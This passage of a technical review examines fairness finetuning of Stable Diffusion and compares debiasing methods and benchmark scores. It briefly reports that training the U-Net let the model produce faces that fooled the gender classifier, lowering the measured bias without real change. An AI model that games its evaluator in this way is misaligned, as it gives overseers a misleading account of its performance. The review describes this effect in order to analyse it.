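The other loss keeps the faces realistic. It compares each generated face with the most similar face in a set of real photographs, $\mathcal D_F$:

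$$\mathcal L_{\text{face}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\max_{F\in\mathcal D_F}\cos\left(\text{emb}(x^{(i)}_{\text{face}}),\text{emb}(F)\right)\right)$$

Here $\text{emb}$ is a face recognition network that turns a face into a vector. The published formula has a minimum in place of the maximum used here, but a minimum would select the least similar photograph. The accompanying text refers to the "closest face", so the minimum is probably a misprint. The photographs come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, for gender finetuning and from FairFace for the other experiments.

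Training minimises the alignment loss plus the other two, each multiplied by its own weight: $\lambda_{\text{img}}$ for image preservation and $\lambda_{\text{face}}$ for face realism.

The right value of $\lambda_{\text{img}}$ depends on whether the original image already matches its target. An image of a man needs no change if the target is "male", but if the target is "female", the face has to change, and a strong preservation loss would work against the alignment loss. For gender, Shen and colleagues used a weight of 8 when the original matched its target. When it didn't, they used 1.6 for the area outside the face and 0.32 for the face. If a male firefighter should become a woman, the loss therefore penalizes changes to the helmet and the fire engine five times as heavily, per unit of dissimilarity, as changes to the face.

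For race, the three weights were 6, 3.6 and 1.08, which keep the pictures that must change closer to their originals than in the gender experiment. The face realism weight was 1 for gender and 0.1 in the other experiments. If the detector finds no face in a picture, only the image preservation loss applies, so a picture of a landscape still trains the model to keep landscapes unchanged.

### Why the exact gradient explodes

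Training needs the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Each training iteration then moves the weights in the direction that should lower the loss. The classifier and the image decoder pose no special difficulty because each runs once, but the U-Net runs at every denoising step, using the previous run's result as input.

Repeatedly substituting the sampling formula into itself gives the final latent grid $z_0$ as a sum in which each step's noise prediction $\epsilon^{(t)}$ has its own weight:

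$$z_0=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\,\epsilon^{(t)}+\text{noise terms},\qquad A_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The noise terms are the starting noise and the fresh noise of each step, and neither depends on the weights. At first sight the gradient should be a similar sum. But a change to the noise prediction at one step also alters the grid that every later step receives, and so alters the later predictions. The exact derivative with respect to the U-Net's weights $\theta$ is

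$$\frac{dz_0}{d\theta}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\,\mathbf B_t\,\frac{\partial\epsilon^{(t)}}{\partial\theta},\qquad \mathbf B_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t-1}\left(\mathbf I-\frac{\beta_s}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}}\,\frac{\partial\epsilon^{(s)}}{\partial z_s}\right)$$

with $\mathbf B_1=\mathbf I$, the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Steps count down from $T$ to 1, so $\mathbf B_t$ has one factor for each step that still follows step $t$. Each factor describes how a small change in the grid grows or shrinks on its way through one U-Net run.

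Products of this kind can grow exponentially. If every factor enlarged a change in some direction by 10 per cent, 19 factors would multiply that change by about 6 and 49 factors by about 107. The earliest denoising steps, which have the most factors, would then dominate the gradient.

The coupling also makes the gradient erratic. With three steps, the first has $\mathbf B_3=(\mathbf I-\mathbf J_1)(\mathbf I-\mathbf J_2)$, where $\mathbf J_s$ abbreviates the second term of each factor. This expands to $\mathbf I-\mathbf J_1-\mathbf J_2+\mathbf J_1\mathbf J_2$. The $\mathbf I$ term is the direct route to the final grid, and the other three terms are routes that pass through other noise predictions. With 20 steps, the first step has $2^{19}$ (about 524,000) routes, and random variation in any factor affects half of them.

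Shen and colleagues could not compute these matrices directly because doing so would take too much computation. Instead, they replaced the part of the gradient that comes from the loss and the decoder with random numbers, and estimated the size of each step's contribution over 20 runs. With the full product, both the size and the variance rose sharply towards the noisy end of the process, but neither did when $\mathbf B_t$ was left out.

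*Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) describes the same exponential growth in flow matching models, a related family in which the network predicts the direction from noise to picture.

### What adjusted direct finetuning drops

Adjusted direct finetuning replaces every $\mathbf B_t$ with the identity matrix and every $A_t$ with 1:

$$\left(\frac{dz_0}{d\theta}\right)_{\text{adjusted}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial\epsilon^{(t)}}{\partial\theta}$$

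Replacing $\mathbf B_t$ removes the coupling between steps. The gradient calculation treats each noisy grid as a fixed input, as if it didn't depend on the weights, and keeps only the direct effect of each noise prediction on the final grid. The program still generates pictures in the usual way, so the replacement changes only the gradient of the loss.

The program replaces $A_t$ to give all steps equal influence. It divides each step's gradient by its $A_t$ and rescales the results by the geometric mean of these weights, which keeps the overall size of the gradient similar. The correction uses the weights of the original sampling formula, but training uses a faster formula, so the steps' influence is probably only approximately equal.

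The result is no longer the true gradient, because it omits how a change at an early step alters the input to later steps. Following it is not guaranteed to lower the loss, so the justification is mainly experimental.

Shen and colleagues compared three gradients, with three random runs each, by training only a soft prompt on the image preservation loss with one fixed target picture. With the exact gradient, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 iterations. It fell once they removed the coupling, even with the unequal weights $A_t$ still in place, and equal weights made training steadier. The coupling was thus the main fault in this test. However, the task was much simpler than balancing demographic groups, and they don't report a fairness run with the exact gradient.

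Other experiments show that exact gradients sometimes work. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 through all 50 denoising steps to raise scores for qualities such as attractiveness, and did better than earlier methods based on reinforcement learning. But their gradients also grew with the number of steps. For the attractiveness score, results worsened once they traced the loss back through more than ten steps, and capping the size of the gradient only partly fixed this. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), two rounds of full training left the model generating the same image for every prompt.

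*Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest independent test. It also treats the U-Net's input as fixed. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps, training all the steps worked only with this change. Without it, the gradient rose sharply once training covered about 15 steps or more. Together these results suggest that the exact gradient is unreliable but not always useless, and that removing the coupling is a sound remedy.

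A common alternative is to trace the exact gradient back through only the last few steps. This saves computation, and Clark and colleagues found that training on the last step alone could change the whole image. But the shortcut has limits. When Wu, Hao and colleagues rewarded left-right symmetry, which depends on the overall layout, their method reached an asymmetry of 0.06, while five variants of earlier methods stayed above 0.72. Shen and colleagues didn't compare their adjustment with this shortcut, so it is unclear whether the last few steps would be enough to balance sex or race.

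Later researchers disagree about how much of the gradient to drop. *ADT* (2025), a finetuning method for diffusion models, argues that removing only the coupling still gives early steps too much weight. It therefore equalises the scale across steps, much as Shen and colleagues did by setting $A_t$ to 1. *LeapAlign* (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that treating the U-Net's input as fixed discards useful information and leaves the optimisation incomplete. It condenses sampling into two large leaps, which keeps the chain short enough to retain some of the coupling. Neither argument concerns demographic bias, but LeapAlign's criticism applies in principle to fairness finetuning too.

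### What Shen and colleagues trained, and the cost

The main experiments changed only the text encoder, using a LoRA correction of rank 50. For one of the encoder's 768 by 768 weight matrices, LoRA trains two thin matrices with 76,800 numbers in total, compared with 589,824 in the original. The U-Net receives the same text vectors at every denoising step, so a small change to the encoder can influence the whole process. Shen and colleagues also tried training the U-Net, both networks together, or only five soft tokens. They recommend changing the text encoder or the prompt because training the U-Net could harm skin texture and help the model mislead the classifier.

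The training prompts followed the template "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person" and covered 1,000 occupations. Another ten served for validation and 50 for the final test. The race target was 25% for each of the four classes in Shen and colleagues' bias metric: Black, Indian, Asian, and a combined class of white, Middle Eastern and Latino.

| Attributes | Pictures per batch | Threshold | Iterations | Hours on eight A100 chips |
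|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 24 | 0.8 | 10,000 | 48 |
| Race | 32 | 0.8 | 12,000 | 48 |
| Gender and race | 32 | 0.6 | 14,000 | 48 |
| Gender, race and age | 40 | 0.7 | 14,000 | 56 |

At 24 pictures per iteration, the gender experiment generated about 240,000 pictures with the model being trained, not counting the originals from the frozen copy. If each batch used one occupation, as in the description of the loss, each occupation came up about ten times. Shen and colleagues saved the model every 200 iterations and reported results for the best saved version.

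Computing the gradient also takes a lot of memory, because it normally requires storing the intermediate results of every U-Net run. Gradient checkpointing stores only a few of these results and recomputes the rest when needed. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, it reduced memory use from 512 to 15 gigabytes. Shen and colleagues also used checkpointing, stored the model's numbers at half the usual precision, and chose a fast sampler that needs only about 20 steps. They varied the number of steps randomly from 19 to 23 so that the model wouldn't adapt to one schedule.

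Forty-eight hours on eight chips is 384 chip-hours, about a four-hundredth of the 150,000 listed in the model card for the original training. Fair Diffusion, by contrast, requires no training. Finetuning also has to be repeated for each new target distribution. People who want one of the published targets can skip it, because Shen and colleagues released their trained corrections along with the code. They tested the code on two or more A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory each.

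Han and colleagues criticise fairness finetuning for its "highly complex gradient chains" and the computing burden they cause. They also group it with methods that they say mostly train all of a model's parameters, but its main experiments train only a LoRA correction to the text encoder. Their criticism of the gradient chains is fairer, since even the adjusted gradient must pass through the U-Net at every step. Their method, LightFair, also trains a rank-50 correction to the text encoder, but its loss compares text vectors with picture vectors and needs no gradient through the U-Net. They report that its training burden is a quarter of that of existing methods. They ran all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card, mostly with six occupations.

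## Fairness finetuning: what it changed and where the gains shrank

Shen and colleagues finetuned the base model on gender and race jointly, then tested it on pictures of workers in 50 occupations kept out of training. They labelled the faces with separately trained classifiers. Compared with the base model, the average gap in frequency between pairs of groups fell by 71 to 79 per cent, depending on the attribute.

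| | Base model | After joint training | Highest possible gap | Gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | .67 | .16 | 1.00 | .06 to .10 |
| Race | .42 | .09 | .50 | .04 to .06 |
| Gender and race combined | .21 | .06 | .25 | .03 |

A gender gap of .67 means the more common sex made up 83.5 per cent of the people in an average occupation, and a gap of .16 means 58 per cent. For race, a gap of .42 could mean that 88 per cent of people belonged to one group and 4 per cent to each of the other three, and a gap of about .09 could mean shares of 34, 27, 22 and 17 per cent.

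The last column has ranges because the sample size is uncertain. The paper specifies 60 pictures per occupation for gender and 80 for race, but it reports a gender gap of .01 for "geologist", which is too small for 60 pictures, since even 31 men and 29 women make a gap of .03. Shen and colleagues probably scored the jointly trained model on the 160 pictures generated for the combined groups. If so, chance explains less of the remaining gap, and a slight real imbalance is left.

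The gender gap also varied less between occupations, with a standard deviation of .13 instead of .29. The gap for "farm equipment service technician" fell from .95 to .10. For "cardiologist", it rose from 0 to .10, a change small enough to be due to chance.

### Four other methods on the same test

Shen and colleagues tested four earlier methods on the same 50 occupations. They discuss Fair Diffusion but didn't test it, so their paper doesn't show whether it works better than fairness finetuning.

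*How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (Bansal, Yin and colleagues, 2022) studied Ethical Intervention, the simplest of the four methods, which adds a clause to the prompt, such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concept Algebra, which treats a concept such as gender as a subspace of the model's internal representation and edits only that subspace. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which rewrites the matrices that process the text vectors in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) introduced debiasVL, which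 transforms the text vectors so that "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" end up close together.

| | Corrected for gender: gender gap | Corrected for race: race gap | Corrected for both: gender gap | Corrected for both: race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | .67 | .42 | .67 | .42 |
| debiasVL | .98 | .38 | .99 | .47 |
| UCE | .59 | .40 | .72 | .36 |
| Ethical Intervention | .56 | .37 | .55 | .35 |
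| Concept Algebra | .47 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Fairness finetuning | .23 | .12 | .16 | .09 |

Fairness finetuning did best in every column, by a wide margin. But the test favours a method that learns from a thousand occupations and then handles new ones, and this matters most for UCE. Gandikota and colleagues measured UCE on 35 professions that they had edited, using 250 pictures of each. Their measure, which equals the gender gap when the target is half women and half men, fell from .67 to .22, close to fairness finetuning's .23. CLIP both guided the editing and labelled these pictures, so .22 may understate the remaining gap.

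UCE corrects listed professions one by one and is designed to leave other concepts unchanged. Shen and colleagues used it to edit the occupations in Gandikota and colleagues' paper, then tested it on their own 50 occupations, where the gap fell only to .59. Their comparison shows that fairness finetuning carries over to new occupations much better, but it doesn't show that UCE fails on the occupations it edits.

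The poor result for debiasVL also depends on the set-up. Chuang and colleagues developed it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and reported modest gains on 20 professions they had not used to fit it. Converted to the pairwise gap, their gender result is a fall from .58 to .50. Shen and colleagues then tried two image models, two prompt templates and two lists of occupations for fitting the transformation:

| Image model and prompt | No correction | Fitted on Chuang and colleagues' occupations | Fitted on Shen and colleagues' occupations |
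|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, "A photo of a …" | .66 | .52 | .78 |
| 2.1, "a photo of the face of a …, a person" | .67 | .49 | .49 |
| 1.5, "A photo of a …" | .61 | .92 | .38 |
| 1.5, "a photo of the face of a …, a person" | .67 | .99 | .98 |

The main comparison uses the last row, where debiasVL made the gender gap much worse, at .98, and the images for nearly every occupation showed only one sex. With a shorter prompt, the same method on the same image model had a gap of .38. Shen and colleagues kept the strength setting that Chuang and colleagues had chosen for the newer model, and tuning that setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5 might have helped. The table is good evidence that debiasVL is fragile, but .98 is not a fair estimate of the best it can do.

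### Attributes left out of the training

When Shen and colleagues trained for gender alone, the gender gap fell to .23, but the racial gap barely changed, from .42 to .44, and neither did the combined gap, from .21 to .20. The model now generated men and women in more equal numbers, but most of them still belonged to the same racial group.

Training for race alone lowered the racial gap to .12 and raised the gender gap from .67 to .74. The gender gap varies so much between occupations that a rise of .07 could be due to chance. Training for race could plausibly widen the gender gap, though, because Stable Diffusion produces mostly one sex for some racial descriptions. Gandikota and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of two prompts and found men in 48 per cent of those for "a black person" and 96 per cent of those for "a native american person".

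Joint training reduced the gender gap to .16, compared with .23 when training for gender alone, and the race gap to .09, compared with .12 when training for race alone. This doesn't prove that the two goals help each other, because the joint run also lasted longer, used a lower confidence threshold, and took its gender labels from a classifier trained on different photographs. The figure for geologists suggests that Shen and colleagues also tested the joint model on more pictures, in which case chance would have inflated its measured gaps less.

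Age shows the same problem more clearly. In the base model's pictures, 20.2 per cent of people were old, defined here as about 40 or over. After joint training on gender and race, the share fell to 14.7 per cent, although the training didn't reward younger faces. Adding women could explain the drop if the base model tends to draw them younger than men, but the paper doesn't test this.

Shen and colleagues then added age as a third goal, with a target of 25 per cent old people in every occupation. The average share rose to 24.8 per cent. The gaps for gender and race were .15 and .09, practically the same as without the age goal.

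Training brought the average share of old people close to 25 per cent, but the base model was only five points away, so the differences between occupations are more informative. The base model drew senators only as old people and also made custodians, butchers and inventors unusually old. Across the 50 occupations, the share of old people had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, which training for age reduced to 9. With samples of 60 to 160 pictures, chance alone would produce between 3 and 6 points, so some real differences remained, but the strong association between certain jobs and old age had mostly gone.

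### Prompts unlike the training template

These fairness finetuning results all come from prompts that use the training template. Shen and colleagues also tested the jointly trained model on other kinds of prompt. They separately trained a new model on four kinds of prompt at once: plain occupations, sports, occupations with a style or context, and descriptions of a person.

| Test prompts | Gender gap | Race gap | Combined gap |
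|---|---|---|---|
| **Model trained on one template** | | | |
| New occupations, same template | .67 → .16 | .42 → .09 | .21 → .06 |
| 40 natural prompts | .60 → .32 | .39 → .30 | .19 → .14 |
| Two people, largest face | .46 → .26 | .45 → .14 | .21 → .09 |
| Three people, largest face | .48 → .26 | .44 → .16 | .21 → .09 |
| **Model trained on four kinds of prompt** | | | |
| New occupations | .67 → .23 | .42 → .10 | .21 → .07 |
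| Sports | .56 → .37 | .38 → .11 | .19 → .08 |
| Occupations with a style or context | .41 → .31 | .37 → .19 | .18 → .11 |
| Personal descriptors | .37 → .18 | .36 → .13 | .17 → .07 |

The gains shrank most on the 40 natural prompts. These are occupation-related captions from LAION-Aesthetics, a set of web pictures, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." and "jazz pianist". The gender gap fell by about half, but the racial gap fell by less than a quarter, from .39 to .30. A racial gap of .39 can mean that about 84 per cent of people belong to one group, and a gap of .30 can still mean that 70 per cent do. On templated prompts, the same finetuned model had come close to equal shares.

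Results varied a lot between prompts. For "A chef in a white coat leans on a table", the gender gap fell from .84 to .03, but the racial gap fell only from .45 to .32. For "portrait of a flamenco dancer", both gaps stayed high, at .59 and .38. Still, Shen and colleagues report in the first version of their paper that the gender gap fell on 36 of the 40 prompts and the racial gap on 37. The other methods did worse on these prompts too. UCE came closest, with gaps of .51 for gender and .36 for race.

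In that version they suggest that the remaining bias may come from training on a single template. Their experiment with four kinds of prompt only partly tests this. Its training set included 150 prompts with a style or context. On 19 new prompts of this kind, the racial gap fell by about half, more than on the 40 natural prompts, but the gender gap fell by only a quarter. Because the two sets of test prompts differ, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training prompts.

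Some of the remaining gender gap on those 19 prompts may not be bias. The prompts include one for "blonde sailor moon", a female cartoon character, and one for an "old barbarian warrior with trucker mustache". A model that follows such prompts should draw mostly one sex, but the metric counts this as a gap. With only 19 prompts, a few cases like these can noticeably raise the average.

For sports, the model trained on "a person playing …" prompts covering 250 activities and was tested on other sports. The racial gap fell almost as far as it did for occupations, but the gender gap fell only to .37, so the more common gender still made up more than two thirds of the players. The paper offers no explanation for this result. Results were better for personal descriptors, such as "person standing in front of cave", even though the model trained on only 40 of them.

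The model trained on more kinds of prompt had a larger gender gap for plain occupations than the model trained on occupations alone (.23 compared with .16). Shen and colleagues also noticed a side effect: more of the people in the images combined male and female features, such as a man with pink lipstick. They don't count how often this happened.

The group prompts were for "the faces of two" or "three" people in each occupation. When only the largest face was counted, the gender gap fell to .26 for both group sizes, and the racial gap fell to .14 for two people and .16 for three. When every face was counted, the gender gap was lower, at .18 and .16, while the racial gap was .15 and .19. Counting more faces reduces the part of the gap that comes from chance. The largest face may also belong more often to the sex that the base model favours, but the paper doesn't examine this. Neither method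 measures how mixed a single picture is.

### When the classifier and the viewer disagree

Shen and colleagues also compared training different parts of the model, this time for gender alone. The two similarity columns show how closely each finetuned model's pictures match the base model's pictures from the same prompts and noise, with 1 as the maximum.

| Part trained | Gender gap | Similarity by CLIP | Similarity by DINO |
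|---|---|---|---|
| None | .67 | | |
| Five soft tokens | .24 | .70 | .62 |
| Text encoder | .23 | .77 | .70 |
| U-Net | .22 | .90 | .87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | .17 | .80 | .74 |

The five soft tokens contain only 3,840 numbers, yet they reduced the gender gap almost as much as training the text encoder or the U-Net. Adding the same five vectors to every prompt therefore removed most of the measured gender bias for this template. The soft tokens also changed the pictures more than the other options did.

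The U-Net may not be the best single part to train, even though training it gave a slightly lower gap and kept the pictures closest to the originals. The training sometimes damaged skin texture. It also produced faces that the classifier assigned to one sex but that looked like the other to the paper's lead author, who reviewed examples and marked the mismatches. The pictures may therefore have stayed similar partly because the people in them changed less than the gender gap suggests.

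Suppose, for example, that viewers see 75 men and 25 women in 100 pictures, a gap of .50. If training has altered 14 of the men in small ways that make the classifier label them female, the classifier counts 61 men and 39 women, a gap of .22. The usual correction for labelling errors wouldn't help, because it relies on accuracy rates measured on other pictures. Here the training has made the classifier less accurate, and only in the direction that lowers the measured gap.

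Using a separate classifier for the evaluation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs may rely on the same cues, so they may misclassify the same faces. Shen and colleagues argue that training the text encoder or the prompt instead makes the model more likely to change a person's whole appearance, not just fine details in the pixels. That is a good reason to trust their main results, which come from the text encoder, more than the U-Net results. But they don't report how often people and the classifier disagreed for either kind of training, and they have no human count to confirm the gap of .16.

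Results from debiasVL suggest that such a count would be worthwhile. Chuang and colleagues had CLIP label one set of pictures and people label another, both from the same 20 test professions. They measured how far the generated shares were from equal shares, so lower is better.

| | Gender, by CLIP | Gender, by people | Race, by CLIP | Race, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | .412 | .472 | .528 | .723 |
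| With debiasVL | .354 | .372 | .455 | .589 |

Human labels showed an improvement for both attributes, as CLIP's labels did, but they showed much more racial skew both before and after the correction. The human labels covered fewer pictures, which explains little of the difference. Chuang and colleagues had also considered a classifier trained on FairFace and rejected it because it performed poorly on generated pictures. Shen and colleagues trained their race classifiers on FairFace photographs too. The size of the remaining racial gap is therefore less certain than the improvement.

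### Picture quality and prompts about other things

Averaged over the 50 occupations, the finetuned model's pictures matched their prompts as well as the base model's did, with a CLIP similarity of .39 for both. But they differed considerably from the base model's pictures. After joint training, the similarity between the two sets was .67 by CLIP and .58 by DINO, compared with .79 and .74 for UCE. Shen and colleagues argue that some visual change is necessary, because a picture of a white man can't become one of an Indian woman without changing. Ethical Intervention changed the pictures slightly more than fairness finetuning did, with similarities of .63 and .55, but removed far less bias.

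To check whether finetuning had harmed other kinds of images, the researchers used 19 prompts written by real Stable Diffusion users, covering celebrities, animals, landscapes and cartoon figures. They generated six images per prompt with each of two models, the base model and the jointly trained one, starting from the same noise. Most pairs looked much alike, and the finetuned model could still generate a squirrel in the style of the Mona Lisa or a dinosaur in a New York street.

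The most noticeable damage was that some pictures became less natural and smooth. One face had an odd texture, and several cartoon illustrations looked noisier. The finetuned model also seemed worse at drawing the rapper Snoop Dogg. These are the lead author's impressions of 114 pairs of pictures, so they can reveal a kind of damage but not how common it is. The base model sometimes produces unnatural pictures too.

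Shen and colleagues also used one prompt to test whether the finetuned model would still follow a request for a specific gender. They generated 36 pictures with each model for "A beautiful painting of woman by Mandy Jurgens". The finetuned model kept drawing women, although it had been trained towards equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. It drew more Asian women than the base model did, but no more Black or Indian women. Shen and colleagues conclude that fairer results for general prompts would require training on a wider range of prompts.

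## The three methods on one benchmark

The Friedrich, Clemmer and Shen teams each tested their own method with their own prompts and target, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Luo and colleagues tested all three on BiasIG's prompts, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 8 images per prompt. They published the scores first in the BIGbench preprint and then in BiasIG.

The comparison uses only implicit prompts, about a tenth of the 47,040, so each method's score comes from roughly 4,700 prompts and 38,000 pictures. In BIGbench, Luo and colleagues list 20 denoising steps, a guidance scale of 7 and pictures of 512 by 512 pixels for the base model, Fair Diffusion and PreciseDebias. Where fairness finetuning should appear, the list has a row labelled "VD", probably short for their own method, VersusDebias, and its settings are the same.

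| | Implicit bias score | Gain over the base model | Share of the distance to 100 | Manifestation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.64 | | | 64.03 |
| Fair Diffusion | 89.18 | 2.9% | 19% | 58.34 |
| Fairness finetuning | 92.29 | 6.5% | 42% | 55.92 |
| PreciseDebias | 93.44 | 7.8% | 51% | 57.59 |

### How large the gains are

The gains are larger than chance variation would explain. Luo and colleagues ran the unmodified base model ten times, with 1 to 16 pictures per prompt, and its implicit score stayed between 85.96 and 86.71.

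The percentage gains look small because the base model already scores 86.64, so even a perfect score of 100 would be a gain of only 15.4 per cent. The fourth column instead divides each gain by the 13.36 points between the base model's score and a perfect one. By this measure, PreciseDebias closes half the gap, fairness finetuning two fifths and Fair Diffusion a fifth.

Covering half the distance to a score of 100 doesn't mean removing half the bias, though. Suppose the target is equal shares, and a model that drew only men now draws 80 men and 20 women. Its implicit score rises from 85.4 to 92.9, also 51 per cent of the distance to 100, but men still outnumber women four to one.

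Luo and colleagues describe the results differently in two papers, although the scores of Fair Diffusion and PreciseDebias are the same in both. In an early version of BIGbench, they wrote that the effects of the debiasing methods "are not obvious". In BiasIG, they first describe the methods as having "limited efficacy" and later call PreciseDebias's 7.8 per cent "substantial".

Part of the disagreement comes from which model each method is compared with. SDXL, the larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, scored 89.32 without debiasing, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Fair Diffusion scored 89.18. Switching to SDXL would therefore have improved the score about as much as adding Fair Diffusion to the older model. PreciseDebias and fairness finetuning scored higher than all eight unmodified models in the benchmark.

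### What Luo and colleagues ran

PreciseDebias normally aims for the racial shares of the US workforce, but BiasIG scores race against the world population. In Clemmer and colleagues' own tests of PreciseDebias, about two thirds of the people pictured were white. Against an invented world population of 20 per cent white, 20 per cent Black, 30 per cent East Asian and 30 per cent South Asian people, that mix would score about 75 for race if the labeller counted the Hispanic people as white, and 81 if it counted them as South Asian. Both scores are lower than the base model's published 85, so PreciseDebias would have appeared to make racial bias worse.

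Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by changing PreciseDebias's target from its original demographic data to world population shares. The early version of BIGbench reports this change and says it was meant to make the evaluation fair. BiasIG gives the same score of 93.44 without mentioning the change. A new target normally requires retraining the rewriter, so the winning score probably belongs to an adapted version, and the version Clemmer and colleagues trained would not have reached it.

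The adaptation is reasonable for testing the technique, since Clemmer and colleagues intended developers to choose their own target. But it gives PreciseDebias a small advantage over fairness finetuning if Luo and colleagues used the weights that Shen and colleagues released, which aim for equal quarters. Images split exactly into equal quarters would still score 99 for race against the invented world target.

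It is less clear whether Luo and colleagues tested the original Fair Diffusion program or a simpler one that edits prompts. The published Fair Diffusion leaves the prompt unchanged and steers the noise prediction. But BIGbench and BiasIG both class it as a prompt-based method. In BIGbench, Luo and colleagues write that it finds a word in a lookup table and then adds a protected attribute to the prompt, and in VersusDebias they write that it adds a gender description.

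If the benchmark ran the original Fair Diffusion program, its settings may have weakened the method. Friedrich and colleagues' sample code has a ten-step warm-up before steering begins, which would take up half of the benchmark's 20 steps. Luo and colleagues also criticise Fair Diffusion for handling only one protected attribute at a time. That may be true of what they ran, but Brack and colleagues applied four edits at once with the same steering technique.

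Fair Diffusion's low score could reflect weak steering or a short lookup table, and a user can lengthen the table. Luo and colleagues report that the method performed badly on prompts missing from its table. BiasIG covers adjectives and social relations as well as occupations, while Friedrich and colleagues tested only occupations. If the table contained half the prompts, and steering covered 38 per cent of the distance to 100 on those but had no effect on the rest, the average over all prompts would be 19 per cent, the same as the published result.

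### Sex, race and age

BIGbench's appendix gives separate implicit scores for each protected attribute:

| | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.85 | 85.24 | 79.02 |
| Fair Diffusion | 98.13 | 86.04 | 80.57 |
| Fairness finetuning | 98.74 | 92.93 | 82.86 |
| PreciseDebias | 94.92 | 96.58 | 78.65 |

In this table, PreciseDebias mainly corrects for race. It moves the score for race 77 per cent of the way to 100, but leaves the score for age almost unchanged and makes the score for sex worse. Fairness finetuning improves all three scores, moving the one for sex 60 per cent of the way to 100, race 52 per cent and age 18 per cent. Fair Diffusion moves the score for sex 41 per cent of the way, but race only 5 per cent and age 7 per cent. These differences partly reflect what each method tries to change. PreciseDebias, for example, never adds an age to the prompt.

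BiasIG compares occupations with the US workforce, where many jobs are heavily male or female. This is the main reason the base model scores 96.85 for sex even though Shen and colleagues found that the more common sex made up 83.5 per cent of the people drawn for an average occupation. If a job's workforce is 95 per cent male, a model that draws only men scores 99.9, while one that draws equal numbers of men and women scores 87.2.

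In Luo and colleagues' tests, PreciseDebias aimed for equal numbers of men and women in every job, and its scores for sex follow the pattern that target would produce. For adjectives such as "rich" and "lazy", where the benchmark's target is the world population and so close to half women, its score rose from the base model's 94.78 to 98.95. For occupations, it fell from 97.17 to 92.46. The overall scores for groups of occupations also fit this explanation. They fell from 88.77 to 83.63 for construction and from 89.03 to 83.09 for production, but rose from 86.50 to 87.68 for the arts. Much of the apparent harm in occupations therefore comes from the method and the benchmark using different definitions of fairness.

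Fairness finetuning also aims for equal numbers of men and women, yet its score for sex in occupations rose to 98.92. One likely explanation is that it fell short of its own target. Shen and colleagues found that it removed only about half of the gender gap on natural prompts, and BiasIG's prompts are also more detailed than a template. When the score is measured against the actual workforce, a partial correction can score higher than a complete one. Suppose a job's workforce is 70 per cent male and the base model draws 95 per cent men, for a score of 96.9. Halving the gender gap would reduce the share of men to 72.5 per cent and raise the score to almost 100. Removing the gap completely would give a score of 96.4, slightly below the base model's.

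### Tables that contradict one another

The breakdowns in BIGbench are inconsistent with one another and with the headline scores. For race, the appendix gives one score over all prompts and one for each of three kinds of prompt. The overall score is an average of the other three, so it should lie between the lowest and the highest of them.

| | Base model | Fair Diffusion | PreciseDebias | Fairness finetuning |
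|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race only** | | | | |
| All prompts | 85.24 | 86.04 | 96.58 | 92.93 |
| Adjectives | 85.83 | 84.33 | 83.71 | 87.46 |
| Occupations | 84.71 | 83.90 | 83.79 | 86.34 |
| Social relations | 86.93 | 84.62 | 85.22 | 82.15 |
| **Sex, race and age together** | | | | |
| All prompts (headline score) | 86.64 | 89.18 | 93.44 | 92.29 |
| Adjectives | 89.37 | 88.48 | 90.13 | 90.55 |
| Occupations | 88.35 | 88.21 | 85.72 | 90.40 |
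| Social relations | 89.20 | 87.53 | 87.86 | 85.30 |

For race, only the base model passes this test. PreciseDebias comes close to eliminating racial bias in the first row, but does slightly worse than no correction in the next three. In the lower half of the table, every column fails, because each debiasing method's headline score is higher than all three of its parts and the base model's is lower than all three of its parts. On the parts, Fair Diffusion scores below the base model for every kind of prompt, and PreciseDebias improves on the base model only for adjective prompts.

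Some outside evidence supports PreciseDebias's high race score. Luo and colleagues compared it with VersusDebias on a different set of occupations, also with world population shares as its target. PreciseDebias's race result was equivalent to 97.8 on BiasIG's scale, up from 84.1 for the base model. The early version of BIGbench also singles out race as PreciseDebias's strong point. The scores around 84 might come from a separate run with the original US target, which would explain why they are so low, but Luo and colleagues don't mention such a run.

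The fairness finetuning results are harder to judge. A race score of 92.93 would fit the large gains that Shen and colleagues reported on templated prompts, and scores of 82 to 87 would fit the much smaller gains on their natural prompts. The fairness finetuning column also contains the most errors. Its overall score for adjectives is 90.55 in two of the appendix tables and 85.30 in a third, which suggests a copying mistake, because 85.30 is also its score for social relations. In the other three columns, the overall score for each kind of prompt matches the average of its sex, race and age scores when sex and race are weighted twice as much as age. None of the overall scores in the fairness finetuning column match that average, which for social relations is 86.8 rather than the reported 85.30.

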